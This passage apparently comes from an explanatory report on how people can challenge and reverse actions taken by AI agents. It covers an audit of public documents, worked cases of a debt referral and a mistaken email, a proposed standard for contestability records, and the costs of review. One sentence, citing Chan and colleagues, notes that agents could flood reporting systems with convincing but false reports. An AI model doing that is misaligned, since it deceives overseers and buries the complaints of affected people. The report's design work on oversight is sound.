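Public documents tend to describe the early stages best. Of the 63 that Shi and DiFranzo examined, 37 clearly described monitoring or traces, 6 showed where a person could intervene, and 4 described an independent check. Only one met the full standard for contestability, which required describing how a person could challenge an action and obtain a review or remedy. Another 28 partly covered contestability, but none of the 46 research papers met the full standard. Thirty documents clearly acknowledged effects on third parties, so a lack of awareness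 does not fully explain the shortage of procedures.

Shi and DiFranzo chose documents for their technical detail, so their audit could miss a company that deals with complaints in its terms of service or through its support staff. But an outsider can hardly use a procedure that a company hasn't made public.

### What a usable challenge needs

Elena's case leaves more time for a challenge than Ruth's email did. Suppose the electricity company had sent her this message on 11 March:

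> Our AI agent plans to refer your debt to a collection agency on 14 March because we have no record of your March payment. You can object by replying with reference 7K4Q-92XM and any proof of payment. We will hold the referral while a member of staff checks it.

The message comes from the responsible company, so Elena does not have to find out who supplied the model or the harness. The reference identifies the action in the company's log, so she does not need to know how the agent works. Once she objects, the company should also have to keep the relevant entries, which it might otherwise delete on schedule. Shi and DiFranzo prefer this selective preservation to keeping every log indefinitely.

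The reviewer needs the power to cancel the referral and access to evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as Elena's bank receipt. If she is right, the company should restore her payment plan and correct its records. If the referral has already gone through, the company should also withdraw the debt from the agency and cover the €45 fee.

Some remedies require other organisations to reverse an action. Chan and colleagues' proposed rollback infrastructure therefore includes ways to request a reversal and to carry it out. For example, the administrators of a messaging system could withdraw harmful messages that agents had spread.

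Easy reversals would make it harder for online merchants to predict demand, and developers and users might supervise agents less carefully if somebody else paid for the mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest making users pay an insurance premium or part of the cost. A reversal can also harm someone the original action did not, so Ruth's colleague should have a chance to object before the agent takes back the room.

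### A proposed standard for challenges

*Contestability Bindings for Authorized Agent Actions* (Pinto, 2026) proposes a standard way to attach information to an agent's action about where to challenge it. In the main example, a platform authorises an agent to suspend the account of a user called Alice. Signed records can prove that the platform authorised the suspension, but they do not necessarily show where Alice can challenge it.

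Under the proposal, the authorisation would include a digital fingerprint of a record that explains how to challenge the action. If the platform later changed the deadline or the reviewer, the record would no longer match the fingerprint. The table lists the main fields and the signed notice that goes with them.

| Field | What it specifies | What it cannot guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | Who receives challenges, and where to send them | That the forum is fair or still responds |
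| Standing policy | Who may file | That it includes the people most affected |
| Procedure | The rules for handling a challenge | That the forum follows them |
| Filing window | How long people have, and which event starts the clock | That the time is long enough |
| Effect policy | Whether filing has no automatic effect, holds the action beforehand or freezes the situation afterwards | That the system obeys |
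| Selection evidence | Who chose the forum | That the forum is independent |
| Affected-party access | How an outsider can obtain the record | That access works when needed |
| Notice | Which action took place, and where to find the record | That the person received or understood it |

Several rules are meant to ensure that people can use the challenge process in practice. The platform cannot start the filing period merely by stating that it sent a notice. Alice must be able to obtain the record without logging in to her suspended account. If the platform alone chose the forum, software that checks the record must report the choice as "unilateral".

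For Elena, a hold would work as follows:

1. Before the agent acts, the system that sends referrals signs a commitment to honour a hold.
2. The company notifies Elena, and proof of delivery starts the clock.
3. Elena files her objection, and the forum issues a signed receipt.
4. The referral system records the hold before it would have sent the referral.

An objection and a referral may cross, so the referral system has to put them in a definite order, and timestamps alone are not enough for that. If Elena misses the hold, a freeze might stop further steps, but only those that the company controls. It could not stop the collection agency from adding its fee unless the agency had agreed to take part. Neither a hold nor a freeze is a remedy, because somebody still has to decide whether Elena is right.

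The proposal is the work of one independent researcher, Pinto, who submitted it on 29 August 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document for possible internet standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops such standards, has not adopted it, and it expires on 2 March 2027. Test programs agreed on how to read sample records after Pinto corrected ambiguities in the text, but Pinto controlled both the specification and the tests. The tested version allows only the effect policy "none", so the tests did not cover holds. Pinto offers no evidence from real deployments.

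### Objections to outside challenges

#### Private logs

The log of Ruth's run may contain her other appointments and confidential notes about the client's competitors. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving each audience a different view of the same record. The client would see the email, the authority claimed for it, the responsible firm and how to get a correction. A reviewer could examine the rest in confidence, though the client would have to trust the reviewer's account of it.

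Even a short public record can reveal too much, for example that a platform has suspended someone's account. Pinto recommends lookup references that nobody can guess and advises against publishing lists of affected people.

#### Objections made only to cause delay

A debtor could object just to gain time, and a business could object to a rival's order. Pinto warns that objections that take little effort could block expensive or urgent actions, and mentions deposits, limits on how often people can object, and rules about who can object as possible safeguards. A deposit would be a poor choice here, because Elena is already struggling to pay her bills.

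A time limit would be fairer. As before, suppose that holding a referral for ten days costs the company €2 and a wrongful referral costs the customer €100. If one objection in ten is justified, the nine baseless holds cost €18 and the justified one prevents €100 of harm. But if people could extend each hold to 60 days at the same daily cost, the nine baseless holds would cost €108, more than the harm prevented. Even a cheap hold therefore needs an end date, and the company needs enough reviewers to decide each objection before then.

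#### The cost of reviewing

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a month that affect customers, people challenge one in a thousand, and each review takes 15 minutes. The reviews would take 250 hours a month, less than two full-time employees' work. If customers' own agents began filing objections automatically and the rate rose to 2%, the reviews would take 5,000 hours a month and need more than thirty employees. Chan and colleagues warn that agents could also flood reporting systems with convincing but false reports.

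The company can save time by grouping challenges with a common cause. Fifty complaints about unmatched payments may need only one investigation of how the agent matches payments, followed by a correction for every affected customer. If most challenges are justified, fixing the agent is a better way to reduce the workload than making it harder to object.

#### Review by another AI

A second model could review thousands of objections quickly, but it would not necessarily be independent. Shi and DiFranzo note that a different model may rely on the same incomplete record and may lack the authority to stop an action. For Elena, the evidence the reviewer receives matters more than whether it is a different model. With only the company's payment records, it would probably agree that she had missed a payment, but if it also had her receipt, it might find the mistyped reference in seconds.

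A cautious company could let the model accept objections when the correction costs little, but have a person check every proposed refusal. This would save the most human review when most objections were justified. The model would accept some baseless objections, but no customer would lose a challenge solely because two models had made the same mistake. The company would still have to provide human review on request where the law gives someone a right to it.

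### When to hold an action

A hold on request is most useful when the affected person can learn of the action before its commit point, the organisation can still stop it, and waiting is likely to do less harm than acting. Unlike a general rule of suspensive effect, it can be limited to the kinds of action that meet these conditions.

| Action | Response to an objection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Referring Elena's debt | Hold it for a few days | The company knows whom to notify, and a short delay costs little |
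| Taking the meeting room back from Ruth's colleague | Hold it until they have agreed what to do | The colleague already relies on the room |
| Closing Alice's account for a minor breach of the rules | Hold it until a reviewer decides | Restoring the account later may not make up for the time without it |
| Locking Alice's account after an apparent theft | Lock it at once, then review quickly | A thief could use a hold to keep control of the account |
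| Publishing criticism of a named person | Publish it, but correct errors quickly | The person could use a hold to suppress true statements |
| Emailing Ruth's client | Send a correction and make up for any loss | The client learns of the email only by receiving it |

When the affected person cannot object in time, only the delegating user or the harness can protect them before the agent acts. The approval request for Ruth's email should therefore include a warning that the client may rearrange other appointments, and the request for the calendar edit should include a warning that somebody else may take the room. If Ruth approves anyway and the date is wrong, her firm should pay to put things right, since neither the client nor the colleague could have prevented the mistake.
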